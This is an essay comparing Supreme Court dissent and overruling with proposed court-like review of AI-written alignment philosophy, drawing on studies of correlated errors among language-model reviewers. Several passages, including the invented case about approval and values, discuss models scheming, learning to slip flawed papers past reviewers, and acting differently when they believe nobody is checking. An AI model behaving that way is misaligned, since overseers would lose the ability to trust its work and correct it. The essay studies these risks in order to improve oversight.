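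Chief Justice Roberts has defended his court against the charge that it discards precedents too readily. Fritze, in *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it's not*, reports his claim that it has averaged fewer than two overrulings a year, well below other modern courts. Pew Research Center's figures support him. They show 69 overrulings in the 20 terms to 1984 and 21 in the 20 terms to 2024. But the recent court decided fewer than half as many cases, so the rate fell only from 2.1 to 1.4 percent of cases. The decisions it overturned had stood for 38 years on average, compared with 29 years over the Court's whole history.

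Such counts include only cases in which the Court said it was overruling a decision or used equivalent language. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015) point out in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent* that justices more often get rid of a precedent they dislike by limiting, criticizing or distinguishing it. A dissenter's view can prevail this way without appearing in any list of overrulings.

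For *When Dissents Matter* (2023), Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward studied influence through the justices' private papers as well as by counting. They found that majorities respond to dissents that seriously threaten their opinions, and that thoughtful, careful dissenting arguments can persuade them. Private papers are better evidence of persuasion than citations, because a justice may write to a colleague about what changed her mind but leave it out of the published opinion.

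### Forgotten dissents

The most admired dissent in American law is probably that of Justice Harlan, grandfather of the Harlan who wrote in *Gideon*, in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). He alone objected when the Court allowed racial segregation on trains, and most people now think he was right. Two years later, in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, he joined another dissent, which argued that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was not an American citizen. Few people remember that dissent, and the Court has never adopted it. In *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the Court struck down an executive order that would have restricted citizenship by birth, according to Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*. People who know only the *Plessy* dissent are likely to overestimate how far ahead of his time Harlan was on race.

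Lists of great dissents are a biased sample, because people compile them from dissents that won and whose victory they welcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Court later overrules 40 of 1,000 decisions that had a dissent and 10 of 1,000 unanimous ones. Decisions with a dissent are then overruled four times as often, but 96 percent of them still stand. A textbook that describes the ten most famous overrulings will make it seem that dissenters usually prevail.

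The full figures would still be useful. In this example, a decision with a dissent is four times as likely to be overruled as a unanimous one, so a dissent is a reasonable sign that a decision may not last. But what later courts decide may not be right. Some of the 960 dissents that they never adopted may have been correct, and the courts may have lacked a suitable case or enough votes.

### How a dissent becomes law

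A dissent can become law because it persuades judges who voted the other way, as may have happened in the flag-salute cases, or because new judges arrive, as in *Gideon* and *Dobbs*. It can also suggest a different way to present the next case. *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority* (Baird and Jacobi, 2009) studies this possibility.

The main example is a park in Macon, Georgia. Senator Augustus Bacon left the land to the city in a 1911 will, as a park for white people only. The city later let black people in, and the board that managed the park sued. The city then handed control to private trustees, who could have restored segregation. In *Evans v. Newton* (1966), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the park had to be treated as public and could not exclude black visitors. Justice Black dissented. He thought the case was about a state's power to interpret wills and trusts, and that nothing in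 the Constitution compelled a city to keep property it did not want.

Bacon's heirs then asked for the land back. The Georgia courts agreed that Bacon would not have wanted an integrated park and gave them the land. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Evans v. Abney* (1970), and Macon lost its park. Black wrote for the majority that the Georgia courts had merely applied Georgia law to a will. His dissent from four years earlier had become law without the Court overruling its earlier decision.

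Baird and Jacobi stress that Justice White, who had been in the first majority, joined Black in the second case. White's move fits their theory, but it did not decide the case. Three of the six justices in the first majority had left by 1970. With one seat empty and Justice Marshall not taking part, the vote was 5–2, and Black would still have won 4–3 if White had voted the other way.

Baird and Jacobi's figures for the 1953 to 1985 terms are better evidence. They looked for cases in which a dissent discussed the balance of power between the states and the federal government and the majority opinion did not. After such dissents, the Court decided more cases in the same field on that basis, and the dissenters' side won significantly more often. This was true of both liberal and conservative dissents. The theory is that the new issue splits the old majority because some justices care about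 it more than about the original one. But a growing interest in states' powers among lawyers could have produced both the dissents and the later cases. And a lawyer can win by finding an issue that splits the majority even if the earlier decision was not a mistake.

Sometimes the public rejects the old rule before the Court does. Krishnakumar (2000), in *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent*, asked how a few dissents became more famous than most majority opinions. One is Justice Holmes's in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. For decades the Court struck down other economic laws on similar grounds. The public turned against these decisions during the Depression, and the Court changed course in 1937. Holmes's dissent became revered only after that. Krishnakumar concludes that the justices used it to mark a change the public had already demanded.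 Later justices went further and used old dissents as authority for new rights, sometimes before the Court had overruled the decisions those dissents attacked.

Before 1937 the Court disliked admitting mistakes, and some dissents became law without credit. In 1870 it held, over Justice Miller's dissent, that Congress could not make paper money legal tender for existing debts. The next year, with two new justices, the Court overruled that decision and repeated Miller's argument about Congress's power to borrow, but did not mention his dissent. It explained the change by saying that a smaller, divided court had decided the first case. Other dissents prevailed through constitutional amendments. The country repudiated *Dred Scott* through a civil war and the Fourteenth Amendment, and when Krishnakumar searched in 1999, she found only two Supreme Court cases that cited its dissents, compared with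 37 that cited or quoted Justice Brandeis's 1928 dissent against wiretapping.

Citations of a famous dissent can also be little more than decoration. Krishnakumar lists 25 Supreme Court opinions that refer to Holmes's *Lochner* dissent as an important text. They include *Roe* and Rehnquist's opinion in *Casey*, in which he argued for overruling *Roe*.

Epstein, Landes and Liptak studied requests that the Roberts Court depart from a precedent. The justices' official reasons for departing from precedent, such as a rule being unworkable, were mostly poor predictors of their decisions. Criticism of the precedent by lower courts and lawyers was a better predictor. Lower court judges regularly have to apply the rule, so their complaints may well be evidence that it is flawed. But the presidents who appoint new justices also appoint lower court judges, so the complaints may only show that the judiciary's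 opinions have shifted.

### *Humphrey's Executor* and Scalia's lone dissent

The most prominent recent overruling is *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 decision that let the President fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Many people expected it to vindicate Justice Scalia's dissent in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). After Watergate, Congress created independent counsels, prosecutors who could investigate senior officials and whom the President could not fire at will. The Court upheld the law 7–1. Scalia objected that the Constitution gives the President "all of the executive power".

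His view gained support among conservative lawyers. Two weeks before the decision in *Slaughter*, Root (2026) noted in *Trump, Scalia, and the Unitary Executive* that Justice Thomas had repeatedly cited the dissent in a 2020 concurrence and that the Trump administration had done the same in its main brief. Root expected the dissent to influence the Court's opinion.

The U.S. Supreme Court cited Scalia's dissent only briefly. Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Court had abandoned the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* long ago, citing a footnote in the *Morrison* majority opinion and Scalia's remark that the majority had thrown *Humphrey's Executor* into a "dustbin". Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that *Morrison* had extended *Humphrey's Executor*. She also quoted a 1990 dissent in which Scalia had said that judges should respect long-standing practice.

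The Court cited Scalia's dissent and came close to adopting his principle, holding that the President may remove at will those who exercise executive power under him. It did not say that it was overruling *Morrison*, which concerned a lower-ranking officer, but Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, thinks that it effectively did. He criticises the decision as a serious loss of checks on the President, while Smith (2026), in *The Daily Signal*, welcomes the end of a "long-discredited" precedent. How much of the dissent the Court adopted is open to argument, and people still disagree about whether Scalia was right.

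The Court has overruled both *Humphrey's Executor* and *Chevron*, though no justice dissented from either. All nine justices agreed on the result in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and it stood for 91 years. If these two decisions were errors, no justice warned of them at the time.

### Evidence that reasons did the work

One simple check is to see what became of the justices who made the original decision.

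| Overruling | Years since the original decision | Justices in the original majority | Of these, voted to overrule it | Of these, had left the Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Barnette* (1943) | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| *Gideon* (1963) | 21 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| *Garcia* (1985) | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| *Dobbs* (2022), of *Roe* | 49 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | 91 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

When a member of the original majority later votes to overrule, new appointments can't fully explain the change. *Garcia*, the last of the three decisions about state employees' wages, is the clearest case in the table. One justice had left since 1976, and his successor voted the same way he had. The result changed only because Justice Blackmun, who had been in the 1976 majority, voted to overrule.

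Blackmun gave a reason for changing his mind that others could check. The 1976 decision protected the "traditional" functions of state governments from federal wage rules, and lower courts had since held that licensing drivers was a traditional function but regulating traffic was not. Blackmun concluded that nobody could apply the test in a principled way. These conflicting decisions came after 1976, so he had learned something. He did not change his mind by much, however, since he had expressed doubts even when he joined the first majority. And although a test that judges cannot apply is a bad one, another test might have protected the states better.

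After several decades the original justices are gone and can't change their minds, so we need other evidence. One useful kind is a vote that goes against a judge's own preferences. In 2005 the Court held that Congress could ban medical marijuana even where California allowed it. Baird and Jacobi recount that Justice Stevens wrote the majority opinion although he agreed with California's policy, and Justice O'Connor dissented although she would have voted against that policy. Both seem to have followed their views of federal power rather than of marijuana. A vote to overrule an old decision by justices who liked its result would be good evidence that its reasoning had failed.

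A prediction in the dissent that later came true would also help. Suppose the dissenters in the oven case had predicted that the plain-words rule would lead trial judges to disagree about which words are plain, and nine years of decisions had shown that they were right. A judge who had voted for the rule because it seemed easy to apply would then have a reason to give it up.

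## The case for court-like review of AI-written philosophy

If a dissent made a prediction, judges can check it against later events. But philosophical work on AI safety often makes no prediction that anyone can test before the answer matters. Researchers also hope to hand much of this work to AI systems, which can write it faster than people can check it.

### Research that only argument can check

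Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and much of it is experimental. Researchers can count how often a language model cheats on a programming task, change its training, and count again. In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith contrasts such work with conceptual research, in which people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and neither experiments nor formal proofs can show whether it is right. His main examples from outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

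Questions in conceptual alignment research include what it means for an AI system to have a goal, how a system might come to deceive its developers, and whether a mixed body of evidence justifies releasing a model. Carlsmith's examples of such work include several 2018 proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, and Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its overall approach to safety.

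Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people can check it, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, although it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. A theorem doesn't count either, because mathematicians can check the proof. But whether a mathematical definition of "deception" captures what people mean by the word is a conceptual question. Some questions stop being conceptual when better AI systems make experiments possible, so Carlsmith counts a question as conceptual if no test is available by the time somebody has to rely on the answer.

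He thinks people have made some progress on such questions but have a weak record of judging the work, since experts disagree for so long. As an example from alignment, Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who complained that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or another researcher, Paul Christiano, although both were honest. If experts disagree this much, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to match the best expert, because people would first have to agree on who that is.

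Readers of a human colleague's paper usually also have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that this evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so readers have to rely more on the paper itself.

He still wants AI systems to do alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow and AI may improve very quickly. He would start with experimental work and then use the automated researchers to develop and test better ways of checking conceptual work.

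### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, doubt that experimental work is such a safe place to start. Somebody still has to interpret the experiments. A developer may find that a model answers honestly in a thousand tests, but cannot safely give it a chance to do serious harm to see what it does. Someone therefore has to judge how much the tests show about what the model would do with that chance.

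Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, nearly everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, even though few people could define exactly what makes it one.

They argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety research even if none of them was trying to sabotage it. Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI systems may be harder to spot:

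- Developers train models to win human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
- Copies of a model share the same training, so many papers may contain the same mistake.
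- AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between papers become hard to trace.
- Some arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

Shared mistakes can badly mislead a developer who adds up the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim) but depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer starts out thinking scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If the shared theory makes all ten papers right or wrong together, they count as one paper, and the chance is still 33 percent.

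Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a shared mistake, because a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone discovers it.

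### What others have proposed to borrow from law

Several scholars have suggested that AI developers could learn from law, though mostly from how judges interpret rules. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a model to a judge who must apply general principles to new cases. Some developers write a list of principles, sometimes called a constitution, and train a model to prefer answers that fit them. Caputo suggests ranking the principles and clarifying them with decided examples, like precedents. The public could help decide these examples. If people who favor different principles choose the same outcome, they have reached the kind of narrow agreement that Sunstein described among judges.

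Caputo also worries about minorities. When the AI company Anthropic drew up a list of principles with members of the public, it kept those that a majority supported and left minority views out. Published dissents can keep such views available, but none of the four parts of Caputo's paper is about dissents or appeals.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a wider range of ideas. AI systems could obey the law, interpret their instructions as judges interpret statutes, or take on duties like those an employee owes an employer. Kolt and colleagues also want AI systems to justify their decisions, and developers to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A safety case is a little like a lawyer's brief, and would give reviewers something definite to examine. But the paper does not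 propose a procedure for appealing against a safety case or for publishing an outvoted reviewer's objections.

Posner and Saran (2026) come closer to an appeal in *Judge AI*. They gave a language model a simulated war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. They imagine AI systems settling minor disputes that need only a mechanical application of rules, with human judges reviewing the results much as courts now review government agencies. They don't work out who could ask for review or how closely the judges would look. Their suggestion is also limited to the easiest legal questions, while conceptual alignment research consists largely of questions that no rule settles.

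Posner and Saran suspect that courts benefit from judges with different philosophies and that a language model may not be able to reproduce this variety, though they do not discuss dissents by AI judges. They also concede that no objective standard shows whether the model or the human judges decided the case better.

### The argument from courts

The case for going further and copying the courts' ways of correcting errors can be put as an argument:

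1. Law and conceptual alignment research both lack a settled standard of what makes an answer correct.
2. Courts reduce error anyway.
3. They do so because of five features: a party with a reason to object, an independent reviewer, a record, dissents that stay available, and the power to reopen a question.
4. People can build these features into the review of AI-written philosophy.
5. Such review would therefore reduce error there too.

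Law and philosophy both lack a standard, but judges have much more settled material to work with. Judges who disagree about the nature of law still agree that the 61st day falls outside a 60-day limit. Philosophers agree about less, though they can usually agree that an argument is invalid, or that its author has misquoted an opponent or ignored a well-known objection. Carlsmith thinks philosophy's clearest progress has been formal, such as proofs that certain combinations of principles are impossible. But readers of a valid argument still have to decide whether its premises are true.

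A deeper difference is that a bad argument about AI would still be bad even if every philosopher accepted it. In law, if Hart is right, standards exist because judges accept them, so what all judges agree on is largely what the law is.

Courts reduce some kinds of error. A reviewing court can correct a mistake that somebody can point to in the record, such as the exclusion of an important witness. Courts did much worse with false evidence that looked convincing, as the cases of prisoners later cleared by DNA show. Nobody has measured whether courts improve the answers to disputed questions of law, because there is no ground truth to measure them against. The courts' experience is therefore a reason to expect reviewers to catch a missing step in an AI-written paper, but a much weaker reason to expect them to catch a false premise that they all find plausible.

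We can't be sure that these features are why courts correct errors, because nobody has removed one of them from a court system and counted the errors. The evidence for each feature comes from separate studies, and some of it comes only from models or from experiments on students and managers. Other things may matter as much. Judges have years of training, many of them cannot lose their jobs over an unpopular ruling, and lawyers who lie to a court risk their careers. The features also depend on each other. Lord Denning saw little point in dissenting in the House of Lords while it refused to depart from its own decisions. An AI company that published dissents but never reopened a question might also gain little from them.

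Some parts of court-like review are easier to build for AI than others. Independent reviewers are probably the hardest, because language models tend to make the same mistakes, and nine of them may count as only about two independent votes. Human reviewers and models with different training would help. AI reviewers have an advantage over appeal judges, who know who won at trial, because organizers can hide from an AI reviewer who wrote a paper and what an earlier reviewer thought of it.

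The record is easier to review in philosophy than in court. Appeal judges defer to the trial court about witnesses partly because they did not see them testify. A philosophical argument has no witnesses, so a reviewer who has the whole text can judge it afresh. Review is still difficult because authors leave assumptions out of the text.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a system that shows users such assumptions. If a user asks whether we should fear death, the system lists the choices the answer depends on, such as whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. It checks that the options are distinct and that none is missing. The user can then change a choice and see what answer follows.

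Fifteen people tried the system on tasks in philosophy, poetry or writing guidelines for AI assistants, and said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer. This is some evidence that people can build a usable record for philosophical questions, but it does not show that readers with such a record catch more mistakes. Ye and colleagues also warn that the reasoning a model writes out often differs from the computation that produced its answer. A reviewer can judge whether an argument is sound without knowing how its author came to believe it, so this difference matters less for review than it might seem.

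Dissents are easy to store, but reading them takes time. Human judges dissent sparingly because it is unpleasant and a lot of work. An AI reviewer could attach a hundred objections to every paper, and the important one would be hard to find. The organizers would have to limit the number of objections or make each one harder to file.

Only people can supply the power to reopen a question. If a company has relied on a paper's conclusion to release a model, somebody must be able to make the company stop and reconsider, because otherwise a successful challenge to the paper is only advice.

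With these qualifications, the argument supports only the narrower claim that court-like review is a reasonable way to look for mistakes that a reader can identify without first settling the philosophical dispute. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does more.

### A philosophy paper has no loser

Appeals let courts find errors with little effort because the losing party knows what went wrong and has a reason to complain. One may object that a paper about the nature of goals has readers but no losing party.

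But some readers do have something to lose. A paper may attack a theory that other researchers have spent years developing, or its conclusion may lead a company to cancel a team's project. These people have a reason to look for flaws in the paper, and they often know the subject well enough to find them. They should have the right to demand a review.

If nobody has a stake, the organizers can create one. Suppose an opponent, human or AI, gains 10 points for each objection that the reviewer upholds and loses 3 for each one that the reviewer rejects. Filing an objection then raises the opponent's expected score only if the chance of success is above 3 in 13, or about 23 percent. The penalty works like the cost of an appeal, which discourages people who expect to lose.

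Experiments with devil's advocates suggest that an appointed opponent may still be a poor substitute for a sincere one. It would be better to show the paper to several reviewers separately and choose as the opponent one who already thinks it is wrong. If they all accept the paper, this is only weak evidence in its favor, because a report that a reviewer found nothing wrong, unlike an objection, gives others nothing to check. The organizers should therefore choose some unchallenged papers at random for a full review.

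### A court's decision counts because a court made it

A supreme court ruling changes people's legal position even if its reasoning is poor. Kolt and colleagues note that people who disagree about whether an act is morally right often still have a formal process for deciding whether it is lawful. Much of the value of courts lies in providing that process. The bakery and the workshop needed to know who would pay for the oven, and other businesses needed a rule they could plan around.

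A panel cannot make it true that a model shares human values. This objection is correct, and it means that one of the main reasons for having courts does not apply to panels that review AI-written philosophy. Even when a reviewing court merely replaces one reasonable view of contracts with another, it gives the whole state the same law, but there is much less benefit in a panel doing this with views about the goals of AI systems.

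Court-like review of philosophy must therefore be justified almost entirely by making answers more accurate. A panel could say that a company may rely on a paper's conclusion for a stated purpose, given the objections so far, but it should not declare the paper true. It should also be much more willing than a supreme court to abandon its earlier decisions. Justice Brandeis's preference for settled rules does not apply here, because there is little benefit in settling on a wrong answer about whether a model is dangerous.

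### Writers may learn to persuade the reviewers

Lawyers are also trained to persuade judges, but nobody retrains a lawyer thousands of times on the same three judges' decisions. Developers can do roughly that with a model, and if they do, Bowkis and colleagues' point about training for approval applies to the review itself.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 flawed papers, 90 with an obvious flaw and 10 with a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious flaws and 20 percent of the subtle ones, so 17 flawed papers get through. The developer then rewards the system for passing review, and it learns to avoid most of the obvious flaws. Of its next 100 flawed papers, 10 have an obvious flaw and 90 have a subtle one, so 73 get through. The reviewers are as good as before at catching each kind of flaw, but they now catch 27 flawed papers instead of 83, which may make the system look more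 reliable than it is.

The best reply is to keep some reviewers' decisions out of training. Carlsmith notes that using a measure to check whether a model is trustworthy is quite different from training the model on it. The developer could train on one group of reviewers' decisions and use another group to check whether the papers have really improved. It could also mix in papers with known flaws to see how many the reviewers catch.

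This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a developer tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one the second group likes best, the developer has begun to select for persuading that group too. Planted flaws are also a poor guide to how many unfamiliar flaws get through, because somebody already understands the planted ones.

### A safety judgment may have to be right the first time

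A court dissent can take decades to become law, as Justice Black's in *Betts v. Brady* did. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems must do the hardest parts of alignment research reliably the first time, because people may not be able to survive or undo a bad enough mistake.

AI reviewers work faster than judges, which helps a little, since they could reconsider an argument a thousand times in an afternoon. But thinking faster cannot give them experience of how a rule works in practice. The justices in *Gideon* had two decades of experience with the old rule, and Justice Blackmun changed his mind about state employees after lower courts had failed to apply the Court's 1976 test consistently.

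Dissents can help correct errors before a decision is made. Justice Scalia's draft dissent gave Justice Ginsburg a weekend to improve her opinion. A company could require an author to answer every serious objection before anyone relies on the paper. It could also require more agreement for decisions it can't reverse. A majority might be enough to start a small experiment, while a single unanswered dissent could block the release of a model.

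Such a rule would also block many sound papers. Suppose nine reviewers each wrongly object to 10 percent of sound papers, independently of each other. Then 61 percent of sound papers will draw at least one objection. If it takes two objectors to block a paper, only 23 percent of sound papers will be blocked, but a flaw that only one reviewer noticed will get through. A company in a hurry will be tempted to overrule the objectors, and no voting rule can prevent that.

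None of this helps if all the reviewers miss the mistake, as all nine justices may have done in *Humphrey's Executor*.

### An invented case about approval and values

For example, an AI system might write a paper arguing that a model that perfectly predicts the approval of its overseers, the people who grade and correct it, has thereby adopted their values. If the paper is right, the model's developer could measure how well the model predicts approval instead of trying to find out what it is aiming at, which is much harder.

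**The record.** The author has to set out the argument in numbered steps:

1. To have someone's values is to rank actions as that person would.
2. A model that perfectly predicts its overseers' approval can rank any actions as they would.
3. Such a model therefore has its overseers' values.

The record also states what the developer wants to use the conclusion for, which is to drop its separate tests of the model's goals.

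Several reviewers read the paper separately, and one who rejects it becomes the opponent. She files three objections. The first is that step 1 is about how someone does rank actions, while step 2 is only about how the model *can* rank them. A chess player might predict every move that would please the other player without wanting him to win. The second is that people sometimes approve of things that go against their values. An overseer will approve a report if its faults are well hidden, and a perfect predictor of approval would predict which faults the overseer will miss. The third is that the paper misdates one of its sources.

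She could support the first objection with Hart's distinction, which Kolt and colleagues discuss, between people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and people who only want to avoid the penalty. A driver who knows where all the speed cameras are can predict every fine without accepting the speed limit. She could also mention that the model in Posner and Saran's experiment responded differently when they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote than when they asked it to decide the case. That shows only that a model's predictions and decisions can differ, but the paper assumes that they cannot.

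In its reply, the AI author gives up its original claim and proposes a narrower one. It now argues that a model has adopted its overseers' values if the model predicts what they would approve of *if they knew all the relevant facts* and acts on those predictions in every test.

Three new reviewers, who don't know who wrote the paper, read the record. They have different theories of what values are, but all agree that the original argument fails. It fails by the author's own definition, because being able to rank actions in a certain way is different from doing so. The wrong date is a harmless error.

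The reviewers split 2–1 on the narrower claim. The majority thinks that a model which acts on its overseers' informed wishes in every test has their values in the only sense that matters to a developer. The third reviewer dissents because she thinks the tests cannot distinguish a model that cares about what its overseers care about from one that has only learned that approval brings rewards.

The dissenter has to name a finding that would give a later panel reason to adopt her position. She writes that the majority is wrong if a model passes the proposed test and then acts against its own predictions when it has good evidence that nobody will check. To look for this, she proposes that researchers give the model the same tasks twice, once with that evidence and once without it, and compare what it does.

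Anyone who reports such a finding can reopen the case without the majority's permission, and new reviewers will hear it. The case also reopens if the developer wants to use the conclusion for a more dangerous purpose than the one stated in the record. In the meantime, the developer may use the proposed test to decide which models to study first, but it may not drop its other tests of the model's goals, because they might produce the finding that the dissenter described.

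Suppose a laboratory reports such a model two years later, and the new panel adopts the dissent. The developer then has a good reason to stop relying on the proposed test. But this does not prove that the dissenter was right about what values are. A defender of the majority could say that the model had its overseers' values and lost them when it learned that nobody was watching.

If no laboratory ever reports such a model, the majority's position becomes somewhat more plausible, but the evidence would be weak because a capable model might realize that the researchers were checking after all. Even perfect experiments could not settle whether a model shares its overseers' values if it always does what they would want, but only for the reward. Some philosophers would say it does, and others would say it does not. Similarly, the judges in the oven case could not use a calendar to find out whether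 a contract consists of its words or of what the parties intended.

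## Experiments with panels, review and dissent among language models

The case about approval and values is invented, but researchers have tested parts of its procedure on language models. They had models vote in panels, discuss their answers, overturn a majority and argue against each other before a judge. Nearly all these experiments use questions with an answer key, because researchers need one to count mistakes. The results therefore apply most directly to mistakes that somebody can check, and less to disputed premises.

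### Nine models that share their mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine models from seven developers counted as only about 2.2 independent votes, though one might expect models from different developers to make different mistakes. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. A second test used other sentences, and in a third the models chose which of two explanations fitted a story better.

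| Percent correct | Majority of nine | Best single model | Nine independent votes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Second test | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| Third test | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |

The panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independent voters with the same individual records would have. On two of the tests, the best model alone would have done better than the panel. But identifying the best model requires an answer key, which people who organize reviews of philosophy don't have.

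Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked. In the main test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9 percent. Equally accurate independent voters would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

Attempts to improve the panel mostly failed. Rewording the question made no difference. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their mistakes became more alike, and the panel went from being worth 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. Mistakes were nearly as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same one, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. Standard statistical methods of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap.

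Some of the models' mistakes may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since the 100 people often disagreed too. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. By the same measure, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The estimate for people is probably too high, because the answer key came from the same people, but it is some reason to include human reviewers.

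### A second opinion on confident errors

An appeal corrects an error only if the second judge tends to be right where the first was wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two kinds of automatic grader: Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no explanation, and ordinary language models, which reason before they grade. One might expect graders that work so differently to make different mistakes.

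Rao and Callison-Burch used seven collections of essays, chatbot replies and dialogues that people had graded. From each collection they took Jev's 12 most confident wrong grades, 84 in all. Three language models graded the same work, and 242 of their 252 grades (96 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, about half would have done so. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answer 95 percent of the time.

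Human disagreement may explain part of this. In the collections with several human graders, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on work the graders disagreed about, so some of them may be defensible.

Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated the effect of having a language model regrade only the work Jev was unsure about. This saved money, but even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the most accurate single grader. Juries that pooled several graders' verdicts did not reliably beat the most accurate single grader.

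If a reviewer refers only the cases it is unsure about, its confident errors don't get a second review. An opponent's complaint or a random check can send such an error to a second reviewer, but that doesn't help if the second reviewer is confidently wrong too.

### Reviewers that like the way models write

A model that reviews AI-written philosophy might also favor it because a model wrote it. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, cites earlier evidence that models rate their own text higher than other text and prefer options that a model has described. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined the second preference and found that models share a general preference for model-written text, but detected no extra preference for their own.

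Choosing a reviewer from another developer would avoid bias if models favored only their own writing, but models from different developers may like the same style. Hiding the author's name does not hide that style. It might help to have a person restate the argument in plain numbered steps before anyone reviews it.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) looked for favoritism among models judging AI-written reviews. AI reviewers read real scientific papers containing planted errors, and three other models, one of them from the same developer as the reviewer, judged whether each review had caught the error. When the judges split two to one, the one from the reviewer's developer was the lone dissenter in 25 percent of the splits on astrophysics papers and 23 percent on machine learning papers, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

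These totals do not show whether the model was biased. A model that favored its relative would rarely disagree with the other two when they said the review had caught the error, but would often disagree when they said the review had missed it. The two effects could cancel out in the total.

### When models withhold their dissent

Like judges, language models can also agree in public while giving a different answer in private. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a team choosing between a right and a wrong answer. They wanted to explain why discussion makes some teams of language models more accurate but leads others to agree on a mistake.

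In each round, every member sees what the others said in the previous round. A member whose private answer differs from the majority answer it sees will state the majority's answer with probability *c* and its own answer otherwise. If it states the majority's answer, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*.

Stated dissent can make the other members reconsider, and their disagreement may make the dissenter reconsider too. The net correction rate, γ, is the number of members who switch to the right answer as a result, minus the number who abandon it, all divided by the number who speak up for it.

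Imagine a very large team in which nearly everyone is wrong and 100 members privately have the right answer. In the next round, this minority loses 100 × *c* × *a* members, who withhold their dissent and then adopt the majority's answer. It gains 100 × (1 − *c*) × γ members because of those who speak up. The right answer spreads if the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when (1 − *c*)γ = *ca*, and solving this for *c* gives the critical withholding rate:

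*c** = γ / (γ + *a*)

If γ is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3, the critical rate is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Suppose the minority starts with 100 members. If members withhold dissent 20 percent of the time, it loses 6 members and gains 16, growing to 110. If they withhold it 70 percent of the time, it loses 21 and gains 6, falling to 85, and it keeps shrinking.

A team can therefore improve its chances if its members speak up more often, which lowers *c*, or become less ready to believe what they have said only to fit in, which raises the critical rate *c**. If they never come to believe such statements, *a* is zero and the critical rate is 1. The right answer then spreads as long as someone states it and γ is positive.

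Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models, on a task in which team members held different clues and had to combine them, as the human groups did when choosing among job candidates. To measure withholding, they asked each member separately for its answer and told it that nobody would see the reply, though they do not claim that this reply shows what a model believes.

Teams gained less from discussion the further their rate of withholding dissent rose above their own critical rate. They withheld dissent less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion.

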